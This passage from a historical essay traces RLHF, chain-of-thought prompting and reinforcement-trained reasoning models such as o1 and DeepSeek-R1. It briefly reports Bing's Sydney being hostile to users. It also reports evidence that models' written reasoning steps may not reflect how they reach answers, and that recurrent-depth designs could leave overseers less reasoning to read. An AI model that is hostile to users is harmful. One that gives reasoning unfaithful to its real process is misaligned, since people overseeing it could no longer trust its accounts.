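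The critic later returned to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* with a new example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which had been hostile to some users. Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. If that guess was right, the critic argued, RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one.

The experiments support the critic on one point. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the version trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time. But no one had tested how well a model would perform if all the same human effort went into demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to make that comparison but found it too expensive.

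The publication record supports Christiano's view that others would have developed the method. In 2019, at the same time as Ziegler's team, a separate group trained a summarizer on a reward learned from human ratings, and another used people's reactions as a reward for dialogue models. *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) also names DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow as an RLHF system, but Sparrow is weak evidence of independent development because DeepMind researchers co-wrote the 2017 paper. The method would very likely have arrived without OpenAI, perhaps a year or more later. Christiano and his critic were closer on the stakes than their tone suggested. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought forward artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, by one to four weeks, while the critic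 estimated eight to sixteen weeks.

### Beside automatic checks

In 2025 and 2026, developers of reasoning models use human preferences alongside verifiable rewards. Lambert writes that these models "still utilize large amounts of RLHF", because many requests have no answer to check. If a user asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, a person or a model has to judge whether the response is clear and complete. Most developers leave out the reward model for sums and code, where Lambert reports that over-optimization is much less of a problem.

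Early RLHF, unlike RL on checkable answers, made answers longer for little benefit, because labellers tended to favour longer ones. Although RLHF is now widely used, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) pointed out in *More RLHF, More Trust?* that developers assumed it made models more trustworthy without testing this rigorously.

### What was visible by 2020

In September 2019, three years before ChatGPT, Ziegler and colleagues singled out dialogue as a particularly relevant use of reinforcement learning from human preferences. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues proposed the method for any task where people can compare samples.

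A forecast of the method would have been even more accurate. InstructGPT used essentially the same preference formula and RL algorithm as in 2017, and the drift penalty from 2019. Its main addition, a first round of training on demonstrations, was already part of the 2020 work on summaries. But a reader who expected human preferences to remain the main reward for RL would have failed to predict the shift to automatic checks.

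The timing could not have been forecast in 2017, when no language model was good enough to be worth tuning this way and the paper dealt only with robots and games. By late 2020, with GPT-3 available and the summarization results published, it was reasonable to forecast a useful assistant within two or three years. According to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, Christiano, the method's leading developer, saw RLHF as a "basic solution" that would clear the way for harder problems, such as having models debate each other to help a person judge their answers. He had expected debate to start working with Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and later wrote that he had been off by about two orders of magnitude.

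## Chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting uses worked examples or a short instruction in the prompt to get a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It needs no further training. A Google paper named the technique in January 2022 and used it to raise a large model's score on one set of arithmetic problems about sixfold. Players of a text adventure game had used it on GPT-3 eighteen months earlier, when the published test scores still suggested that GPT-3 could do only the simplest arithmetic.

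### One problem, two prompts

*Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the technique with a prompt that begins with a solved example about a boy who has five toys and gets two more from each of his parents. The model then has to work out how many hours a week John spends looking after ten dogs if each dog takes half an hour a day.

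In the ordinary version of the prompt, the solution to the toy problem is just the number 9, and a model with 137 billion parameters answered 50 to the dog problem. The other version changes only the example's solution, which now shows that two toys from each parent make four, and that 5 + 4 = 9, before giving the answer. With this prompt, the same model wrote that 10 × 0.5 = 5 hours a day and that 5 × 7 = 35 hours a week, which is correct.

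### Why writing steps helps

A transformer produces each token by passing data through a fixed number of layers, 96 in GPT-3. If the model has to answer immediately, it must do both multiplications in a single pass. Writing out the steps gives it more computation, because each token gets its own pass. The text also stores partial results, which later passes can use through attention. Once "5 hours a day" is in the text, the model only has to multiply 5 by 7.

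Gwern Branwen adds in *NN Inner Monologue* that errors compound across the steps of a problem. If the success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, the success rate on a five-step problem rises from 59% to 95%. Branwen guesses that getting the same gain from a larger model might take more than ten times the scale. On this account, weak models gain little from the technique because they get too many individual steps wrong.

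Models don't usually write out steps unprompted, even though doing so works much better. Branwen speculates that this is because people rarely write out their working in the web text used for training, so the most likely continuation of a question is an answer without steps. The model therefore gives an answer immediately, even when it can't compute it in a single pass and has to guess.

### Algebra, adventure games and scratchpads

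In 2017, Wang Ling and colleagues collected about 100,000 algebra questions with explanations and trained a network to write out an explanation before giving the answer. This required a large, specialized dataset and a network built for the purpose. In 2020, people discovered that a general model could already do something similar if the user asked in the right way.

AI Dungeon is a game in which a language model writes the story as the player types. Its paying players got access to GPT-3 in July 2020. According to Branwen, these players and early users of OpenAI's own service discovered that month that GPT-3 could often multiply numbers if they set up a dialogue in which a character worked through the problem. It failed at most multiplication when asked directly. Alex Reisner told the story in The Atlantic in April 2026. According to *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, Lara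 Translate's summary of the article, the players were users of the anonymous message board 4chan, who asked a character to solve a maths problem and explain it step by step.

Such reports were hard to take seriously. In a collection of GPT-3 anecdotes from the same summer, an AI Dungeon character is given fake wolf ears and then uses them as an example when explaining formal logic. The collector warned that the story came from an anonymous poster and could be fake.

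Zach Robertson, now a doctoral student at Stanford, made a more careful attempt, which Lara Translate dates to September 2020. His post, *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, describes how he got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. One copy of the model returned the first item and another kept the running total. GPT-3 had generated this division of the task itself, with some prompting. GPT-3 still made mistakes with larger numbers. Robertson called the idea unoriginal, though he knew of no earlier implementation, and said he had almost given up several times while looking for prompts that worked.

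The comments under *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly* show why a sceptic could have looked no further. One reader worried that in demonstrations like this the human does much of the work without anyone noticing. Another pasted a similar question into AI Dungeon and got a muddled reply. But AI Dungeon was a poor test of GPT-3. According to a Twitter thread quoted by tra38 in *Misc. GPT-3 Information*, the first response to any custom prompt came from the much weaker GPT-2, to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's service. The developers had also tuned their GPT-3 on adventure stories.

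Other users found versions that needed no steering. The *‘GPT non-fiction’ directory* on Branwen's website lists a 2020 post by a user called blixt, who had GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses. tra38 preserves one such prompt. The answerer in it is asked who was president of the United States in 1955, notes in parentheses that Eisenhower served from 1953 to 1961, and then gives his name. This already has the form of chain-of-thought prompting, applied to factual questions instead of arithmetic.

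The first formal paper on the subject, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021), came out in February 2021, eleven months before Google's. It proposed "metaprompts", short phrases that lead a model to write its own instructions for a task, such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." The paper's examples were not very persuasive. In one, GPT-3 had to find f(f(3)) for the function f(x) = x × x. It worked out that f(3) is 9 but then answered 27 instead of 81. Reynolds and McDonell did not measure how often the phrase helped.

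In November 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues, most of them at Google, published work on scratchpads, in which a language model writes down intermediate results, such as the carried digits in a long addition or the value of each variable as a program runs. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) notes that they tried this both with fine-tuning and with examples in the prompt, and concentrated on programs. Two months later, the main addition by Wei's team was to write the intermediate steps in ordinary language, which let one prompt cover many kinds of problem.

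### The experiments of 2022

Wei and colleagues tested five Google models with between 422 million and 137 billion parameters. They wrote eight worked examples by hand and used the same eight for six sets of arithmetic problems. On the four easier sets the largest models did fairly well anyway, and the steps added little. The other two sets were MultiArith, whose problems take several steps, and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems from OpenAI. The largest model solved the following shares of them:

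| What the examples showed | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 7.6% | 6.3% |
| Steps, then answer | 45.0% | 14.8% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Row of dots, then answer | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| Answer, then steps | 7.6% | 5.9% |

The last three rows test rival explanations. If the steps helped only by producing the right equation, the equation alone should have worked as well. If they helped only by reminding the model of relevant knowledge, steps written after the answer should have worked as well as steps written before it. The dots gave the model extra passes without any written reasoning, and they did not help either.

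On these two sets, writing out steps helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with ordinary prompts. This limit applies to prompting, and much smaller models can now reason in steps because developers train them to. GPT-3 performed about as well as the largest Google model, so the ability had existed since 2020.

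The gain held across different prompts. Two other members of the team wrote their own steps for the same examples, and these also beat the ordinary prompt by a wide margin, as did worked examples taken from GSM8K. The team read the steps behind 50 correct answers to GSM8K problems and found only one answer that came from faulty reasoning. Among 50 wrong answers, 46% had steps that were almost right, with a calculation error or a single step missing. Having a program do the arithmetic raised the GSM8K score to 19.5%, slightly above the 18% scored by a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on 500 examples and also given a calculator.

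These were large improvements, but the scores were still low, and a model that fails 85% of school mathematics problems is not very useful. Later versions of the paper added results for Google's much larger PaLM, where chain-of-thought prompting raised the GSM8K score from 17.9% to 56.9%.

In May 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that the examples were unnecessary. When they added "Let's think step by step" after each question, the accuracy of a tuned successor of GPT-3 rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. They also tried other phrases, including the one from Reynolds and McDonell about splitting the problem into steps, which scored 72.2% on MultiArith. That phrase had been in print for fifteen months before anyone measured its effect, though the model Kojima's team used was also better than the GPT-3 of 2021.

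### When steps help, and whether they show the real reasoning

Chain of thought helps most on problems that consist of steps. According to the titles of two 2024 papers in the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, Branwen's bibliography of the field, it helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning, and it can do harm on tasks where deliberation also makes people worse, such as recognizing faces. The directory also lists a 2026 study by Woodruff and colleagues of leading models that had to answer without writing any steps. According to the directory's summary, they solved three-minute problems half the time. For models that can write steps and use tools, METR's estimates of task length run to many hours. The gap is very large, although the figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ.

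Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) gathers the evidence that the steps a model writes may not describe how it actually got its answer. In 2024, researchers at New York University found that the rows of dots could work in place of readable steps in models trained to use them. Extra passes can therefore be enough by themselves, and the dots probably failed in Wei's test because the model had never learned to use them. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones and saw no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. Another 2025 study, of leading open models, found that 30% to 60% of the steps hardly affected the answers to mathematics questions.

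The last result is weaker than it sounds, because people also write down steps they turn out not to need, and a redundant step need not be false. Kambhampati's finding is harder to dismiss. He compares the steps to people mumbling to themselves to jog their memory, where the exact words matter little.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses much of this criticism. He told Quanta Magazine that a well-known negative study by Apple reflected a training quirk of models that are now obsolete, and that OpenAI's models reason as a person would. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw steps of their reasoning models. The critics Quanta interviewed accept that results from small open models may not apply to the best ones. Nobody in the dispute denies that writing out the steps improves the answers.

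Models may also come to depend less on written steps. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth". In such designs, the network runs some of its layers repeatedly before writing the next token, which adds computation without adding text. People who check what a model is doing by reading its steps would then have less to read.

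### Who was first

Quanta Magazine, like many accounts, dates the discovery of chains of thought to 2022, when researchers named the technique and first measured it thoroughly. In the introduction to the first version of their paper, Wei and colleagues did not claim to be first and cited no earlier work on written steps. In the introduction to the version they presented at a conference later that year, they credited Ling's group and OpenAI with training models to write steps, and described their new idea as combining such steps with examples in a prompt. Neither introduction mentions AI Dungeon.

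Branwen writes that several groups rediscovered the technique, among them the open research collective EleutherAI and the academic teams behind scratchpads and chain of thought. Some of these discoveries were more independent than others. Ling's work came three years before GPT-3, but Reynolds had learned from AI Dungeon users and from Branwen's writing. The Google team then cited the paper by Reynolds and McDonell when discussing how sensitive models are to the wording of prompts. The idea could have reached Google from AI Dungeon this way, though nothing shows that it did. Teams training models on written solutions to mathematics problems had an equally good reason to try steps in a prompt.

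After ChatGPT came out, some people who wanted AI progress to slow down argued online that those who knew the technique had kept it from spreading and so held back the whole field. An opponent replied that the laboratories had often discussed the idea, that it was the obvious thing to try on mathematics, and that the delay had barely affected the pace of progress.

The public record makes it unlikely that the technique was effectively kept secret, though some people may well have chosen not to advertise what they knew. Robertson had posted instructions, and Branwen recalls that GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the discovery widely and that his own page on the model highlighted it. Anyone at a laboratory could have read about it in 2020. The opponent also argued that the technique became popular when models were good enough to benefit from it, and the scores partly support this. GPT-3 could already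 use the steps, but it took PaLM to solve more than half of GSM8K.

### A test score as a lower bound

In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the discovery that the model was much more capable than people had thought. He concludes that it may be impossible to evaluate a model's capabilities reliably before its release. The delay was in fact about two months, because the players had found the ability by July 2020, but this does not weaken his conclusion. OpenAI's researchers had tested GPT-3 on dozens of tasks, including multiplication, and missed an ability that people playing a game found within weeks.

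Some users saw at once that a failure shows only that a particular prompt didn't work. The blog post *GPT-3* made this point in July 2020, and Gwern Branwen's *GPT 3* stated as a rule that sampling can prove that a model knows something but not that it doesn't. One of Branwen's examples is the two-sentence word test that GPT-3 had failed, on which he reports that better prompts raised the score above 70%.

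Taken literally, the rule would make it impossible to show that a model can't do something, since there is always another prompt to try. A forecaster can apply it more modestly by treating a published score as a lower bound. In 2020, such a forecaster would have expected GPT-3's arithmetic to improve without a new model, but wouldn't have known by how much.

It would have been harder to predict which prompting trick would remain useful. Branwen also reported that GPT-3's arithmetic improved enormously when users put commas into large numbers, and a reader in 2020 had no scores showing whether this helped more or less than having the model work in steps. But commas helped because of how GPT-3 split numbers into tokens, a flaw that developers could remove, while steps helped because any transformer can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass, which is too little for a long enough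 problem. tra38 quotes Branwen giving GPT-3 users this second reason for recasting a hard problem as a dialogue. A reader who followed the argument had reason to expect that working in steps would still matter in larger models.

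## From game-playing self-improvement to reasoning trained by reinforcement learning

Developers train a reasoning model on its own written attempts at problems, whereas chain-of-thought prompting does not change the model. The method goes back to programs that taught themselves board games in 2017. Researchers had tried its main parts on language models by March 2022, but the first prominent reasoning model did not come out until September 2024. People in the field disagree about why it took that long.

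### Search as a teacher

Strong Go players often see a promising move at a glance and then check it by thinking several moves ahead. Thomas Anthony and two colleagues at University College London built a training method on these two kinds of thinking in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). They called it expert iteration, and it repeats three steps:

1. A tree search, guided by the network's quick guesses, tries out many continuations and settles on a move that is usually better than the network's first choice.
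2. The network trains to imitate the moves that the search chose.
3. The improved network guides the next round of search, which finds better moves again.

Expert iteration uses search to find good moves and trains a network to reproduce them, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the network also has to find the moves by trial and error. Anthony's team applied it to Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. Starting from random play, their program learned to beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion Hex program.

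DeepMind had separately developed almost the same loop for Go. Its program AlphaGo, which first learned from human games, had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and started by playing random moves.

For each position, AlphaGo Zero's network gives a probability P for every move and an estimate of who will win. The search then runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a path through possible future moves, and at every position along the way it takes the move with the highest total of two terms:

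Q + c × P/(1 + N)

Q is the average estimate for the positions the search has reached through this move, N is how often it has tried the move, and c depends on the settings and on the total number of tries. The search therefore begins with moves to which the network gives a high probability and shifts to moves that lead to positions with high estimates. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 50% and move B only 10%, but the simulations show that A loses a group of stones. If the search tries A 400 times out of 1,600 and B 1,120 times, its probabilities are 25% for A and 70% for B. Training moves the network's probabilities towards these figures, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result of the game.

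After 36 hours of playing itself, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after three days and 4.9 million games it beat that version 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185, which *truth from zero* (2017) puts more than 1,500 points above the best human players. It also won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but had learned from human data as well. DeepMind trained another network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted their moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse.

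The network alone, playing the move it gave the highest probability, had a rating of only 3,055. Searching for five seconds per move added 2,130 points. By the Elo formula, a player that far behind wins about one game in 200,000. Even so, the network without search was nearly as strong as the complete AlphaGo system, rated 3,144, that had used search to beat the European champion two years earlier, in 2015.

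### More training or more thinking

A developer can make a game-playing program stronger by training it longer or by letting it search longer. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much of one can replace the other. He trained about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using about 500 GPU-hours. In the range where more compute helped, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points, and a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games.

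Jared Kaplan, who had led the work on scaling laws for language models, suggested that Jones also vary the size of the search during play. Jones found that ten times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much search compute. A network trained with a hundredth of the compute could therefore play equally well by searching about 225 times as much. This surprised Jones, who had expected search to need much less compute than training. His explanation was that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in all of them.

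*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that another team found similar scaling with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. A comparable measurement of how much thinking helps language models came much later. According to the essay *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024*, Snell and colleagues showed in August 2024 that using extra compute while answering could let a model beat one 14 times larger. OpenAI released o1 a month later.

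### Proofs and school mathematics

The game-playing loop needs a way to judge results without a person. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, pointed out that formal mathematics, like Go, provides one, because a program can check every proof. Their system, GPT-f, was a GPT-style model trained on the roughly 38,000 proofs in the library of Metamath, a formal proof language.

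A Metamath proof works backwards from its goal. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, for example, GPT-f can propose going through 4 + 1, which leaves two smaller goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The second is true by definition. Older provers had trouble generating a useful middle term like 4 + 1, and the two researchers hoped a language model could supply it. For each goal, GPT-f wrote 32 possible steps, a checker threw out the invalid ones, and the search continued with the goals the model had been most confident about.

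Afterwards, the program labelled each goal as proved or not proved. The model trained on these labels and on the proofs it had found, and then searched again with its new estimates of which goals were provable. The table shows how many held-out theorems a model with about 700 million parameters proved:

| Training | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Metamath proofs and some generated exercises only | 31.6% |
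| Pretraining on web text first | 39.6% |
| Pretraining on web text, code and mathematics first | 42.6% |
| The same, plus two rounds on its own proofs | 43.2% |
| The same, plus two rounds on its own proofs and the goal labels | 47.2% |

With more search, the final model proved 56.2% of the theorems in a separate test set, compared with 21.2% for the best earlier system. The Metamath community accepted 23 of its proofs because they were shorter than the existing ones.

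Polu and Sutskever concluded that their results suggested a strategy of continuous self-improvement: "keep training on proofs generated by the prover". This described the direction of research well, four years before o1. In their experiments, however, training on its own proofs alone improved the larger model by less than one percentage point. Nearly all the improvement came from learning to judge which goals were promising. According to *FIMO* (2023), a follow-up that also used expert iteration did raise the share of theorems proved.

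Few people write formal proofs, so researchers next turned to ordinary language. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems on which researchers later tested chain-of-thought prompting. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked those with the right final answer. A second model, the verifier, learned from these marks to estimate whether a solution was correct. For each new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one the verifier rated highest.

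Using a verifier to choose among candidate solutions helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. With more than about 400 candidates, results got worse because the system was more likely to find a wrong solution that the verifier rated highly. Researchers found the same over-optimization with reward models. The model that wrote the solutions never trained on its own successes, so the self-improvement loop used in game-playing systems in 2017 was still incomplete.

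Zelikman and colleagues (2022) extended self-improvement to reasoning in *STaR*. Prompted with a few worked examples, the model writes out steps and an answer for every training problem. When its answer is wrong, the model gets the correct answer as a hint and tries to write steps that lead to it. The developers fine-tune the model on all the solutions that reach the correct answer, then repeat the process. As *Generative Reward Models* (2024) points out, this requires questions and answers but no human-written reasoning.

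After this training, a model with 6 billion parameters did about as well on common-sense questions as a fine-tuned GPT-3, which was 30 times larger. On GSM8K it solved only 10.7% of the problems, compared with 5.8% when trained on the answers alone. The method also needs a model that can already solve some of the problems, and GPT-2 could not get started even on simple arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions cause a different problem, because bad reasoning gets the right answer half the time and so ends up in the training data.

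### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and published results for the full o1. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading ordinary model, solved 12%. o1 could notice a mistake in its own solution and go back, and it approached some problems in ways that surprised OpenAI's researchers, according to the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Its accuracy rose both with more training and with more time to think, as performance had in Hex.

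OpenAI said little about how it had trained o1. The blog post *what is o1; why is it a big deal?* (2024) quotes the company's main statement, that a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. Many outsiders guessed that the method also included something like AlphaGo's tree search. Four months later, DeepSeek published a method that gave similar results without tree search.

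DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to its mixture-of-experts model V3 straight after pretraining. The model received automatic rewards for correct results in mathematics or code, and for keeping its reasoning and final answer in separate marked places. The RL algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had published in early 2024. GRPO compares several answers to the same question instead of using a second large network to predict the expected reward, as PPO normally does.

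Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct, so that two earn a reward of 1 and six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each answer's advantage is its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

correct answer: (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73

wrong answer: (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58

Training then makes every token of the two correct answers more likely and every token of the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers and within limits like those in PPO. A correct answer's advantage is larger when fewer answers are correct, and would be +2.65 if only one of the eight were. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question.

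During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from about 16% to more than 70%, and its answers grew much longer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that they were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the finished R1, DeepSeek therefore trained in four stages:

1. The model trained on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning with automatic rewards followed, including a reward for staying in one language.
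3. The resulting model wrote many solutions. DeepSeek kept the best, added examples of writing and other tasks, and fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples in total.
4. A second round of RL covered all kinds of requests and added reward models trained on preferences.

The third stage is close to STaR, and the fourth brings back RLHF. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have kept updating, preference rewards were feasible only at the end, once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

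| System | How it finds better answers | What checks them | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Tree search | Rules of the game | The search's moves and the winner |
| GPT-f (2020) | Search over proof steps | Proof checker | Its own proofs, and which goals it proved |
| GSM8K verifiers (2021) | Choosing among 100 solutions | Known answers, then a learned verifier | Human solutions only; the verifier trains on right and wrong attempts |
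| STaR (2022) | Sampling, with hints after failures | Known answers | Its own correct solutions |
| R1-Zero (2025) | Sampling several answers | Known answers and software tests | Its own right and wrong answers |

R1-Zero uses neither tree search nor a network trained to evaluate partial solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* describes an attempt at tree search in the style of AlphaGo, which failed for two reasons. A Go player has at most 361 places to put a stone, but a language model chooses each token from more than 100,000, thousands of times in a row. The search also depends on a network that evaluates partial solutions, which proved very hard to train. A reasoning model instead tries an approach, identifies a mistake and starts again, all within a single text.

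Anthony's group had already tried expert iteration without a search tree in *Policy Gradient Search* (2019). A model could learn from its own improved answers without the tree search that had made the method famous.

### Does the training add abilities?

Several studies in 2025, summarized in *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024*, cast doubt on the idea that R1-Zero learned to reason from nothing but a score. A group at Sea AI Lab found that models such as Qwen2.5 already corrected themselves before any RL, and that RL only made them do it more often. A team at Tsinghua University concluded that RL helps a model find a right answer in fewer attempts but doesn't extend the range of problems it can solve. In a third study, RL with random rewards raised a small Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29. Other model families didn't show this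 effect, so it probably has more to do with how that model was pretrained than with RL in general.

Whether the Tsinghua result is a serious criticism depends on what counts as an ability. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 100 attempts. If training raises that rate to 80%, the model could technically already solve the problem. But before training, a user without an answer key couldn't have told which of the 100 attempts were correct.

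In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied a simple task in which models had to determine whether the number of ones in a string of bits was odd or even. Most examples in the training text gave only the answer, while a minority worked through the string bit by bit. The models quickly learned to work through the string correctly, but answering directly was too hard to learn, so their direct answers were guesses. With 50-bit strings and a quarter of the examples worked through, the models' most probable output was still a guess after millions of examples.

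Reinforcement learning fixed this almost at once by making long answers more common. Of 100 sampled answers, 25 are long and correct, and 75 are short guesses, of which about 37 happen to be right, so long answers make up 40% of the correct ones. If the model trains only on correct answers, its share of long answers rises from 25% to 40%, then to 57% and 73% in the next two rounds. Once the share exceeded about a third, the model's most probable output was the long, correct answer. This also explains why reasoning models write more as training goes on, although nobody rewards them for length.

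In this experiment, RL raised accuracy from chance to 100% without teaching the model anything it couldn't already do some of the time. Continued pretraining would have needed an impractical number of examples. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial problems to control what a model had seen before. RL produced gains that the model without RL could not match even with many extra attempts, but only on problems at the edge of what it could already do. The two positions are compatible if RL can make an occasional success reliable, and the model can then use it as a step in solving something harder.

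### Why it took until 2024

Soon after the first reasoning models appeared, a participant in an online discussion asked why nobody had made one in 2022 or early 2023, since the method seemed to involve no clever trick. RLHF had already shown that reinforcement learning worked on language models, the prompt "let's think step by step" was famous, and people had constantly talked about combining the two. The participant added that even if OpenAI was too busy, DeepMind and several well-funded start-ups could have done it.

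Weak base models are the most common explanation, and the one that Lambert favours. GRPO learns only from groups with both right and wrong answers, so its progress depends heavily on how often the model already succeeds:

| Chance that one attempt is correct | Chance of at least one correct answer in eight |
|---|---|
| 25% | 90% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

A model that solves a typical training problem once in a thousand attempts wastes nearly all of its training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that early trials with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and that these models tended to repeat themselves when they wrote longer answers. In experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues, RL could fail if it started too early in pretraining.

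This explains why no model reasoned at competition level in 2022 better than it explains why there were no reasoning models at all. Google's PaLM solved 57% of GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting that year, so RL on school mathematics would have had many correct solutions to reinforce. A model trained this way might not have impressed anyone, but it would have shown that the method worked.

Training was also hard to get right. Polu and Sutskever found that overfitting did little harm in a single round but badly damaged their loop over repeated rounds. In the bit-counting experiments, STaR was the only method that became unstable under some settings, because it never learns from wrong answers and correct ones can be rare. A reply in the online discussion argued more generally that when a new method does worse than the old one, a researcher often can't tell whether the idea is bad or the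 program has a bug, and may need months to find out. A company in a hurry will prefer something that others have already made work.

Money was a smaller obstacle, at least by the time of R1. Each round of GPT-f's training took about 20,000 GPU-hours, a lot for a small model in 2020. But all the training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $294,000 at GPU rental prices, roughly a twentieth of what DeepSeek had reported for V3. A large laboratory could have afforded several failed attempts in 2023.

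Jerry Tworek, who worked on GSM8K and later on o1, gave an interview in January 2026, shortly after leaving OpenAI. According to the summary by Stellar Moments, *Jerry Tworek* (2026), most people were betting on larger pretraining runs, and only a handful of "dreamers" believed in adding reinforcement learning (RL). Tworek thought that RL on games had fallen short because those systems knew nothing about the world, and that pretraining supplied that knowledge.

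Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, remembers the company being more confident. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he says that after GPT-3 the roadmap was "fairly obvious internally" and the company was beginning to experiment with extra compute at answering time. He says it really started to develop reasoning in 2021. He was speaking about five years after the event, and his company turned out to be right, so hindsight may have made the roadmap seem more obvious than it was. The publication record supports part of his account. Sutskever co-wrote the GPT-f paper, which credits Jakub Pachocki, later OpenAI's chief scientist, with inspiring many of its ideas, so some of the same people were evidently working on the problem from 2020 on.

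If McGrew is right about 2021, neglect can't be the whole explanation, because a group that believed in the idea still needed about three years. Part of that time went into methods that R1 later did without. In May 2023 OpenAI published a model that graded each step of a solution, trained on 800,000 graded steps. Six months earlier, DeepMind had compared grading steps with grading final answers. Working on these methods was reasonable at the time, because training a model to judge attempts had helped a great deal in both GPT-f and the GSM8K work, while the evidence for training a model on its own successes was modest. McGrew also gives an example of an obvious idea that took time to carry out. His team knew while training o1 that it should be able to use tools, but they took another six months to release a model, o3, that could.

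DeepSeek had a preview of R1 ready within ten weeks of o1's release, and nearly every major laboratory had a reasoning model within six months. This speed fits the view that the other laboratories had mainly lacked the conviction that the training would work. It fits equally well with the explanation that earlier base models were not good enough for the training, since all of these laboratories had good enough ones by late 2024.

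The delay mattered because the gain was large. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an ordinary model would have needed around ten times as much pretraining compute to match its reasoning counterpart on several science and mathematics tests, although the estimates for Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times. If training compute doubles every six months, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. Roughly half the gain in the Claude models came from training and half from longer answers. Epoch found no improvement on about a tenth of the tests it examined, and most of the tests have answers that are easy to check, which favours reasoning models.

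At the end of 2021, a reader of these papers had good reason to predict that language models would learn from their own checked solutions and would do better with more computation before answering. The reader would probably have expected much of the improvement to come from a search tree or a model trained to judge solutions, and could not have predicted when these advances would come. The most useful figure to watch would have been the share of competition problems that each new model solved at least once in a hundred attempts, because it shows how much reinforcement learning has to build on.

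## Software agents before and after language models

In December 2016, three and a half years before GPT-3, OpenAI set out to build agents that could use any computer program. These agents learned by trial and error, with almost no prior knowledge. They did well at some games but never became useful on ordinary software. Today's agents started from language models that could already read a web page or write a program. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the early agents, now thinks that he and his colleagues should not have attempted them yet, although some of what they built is still in use.

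### Universe and World of Bits

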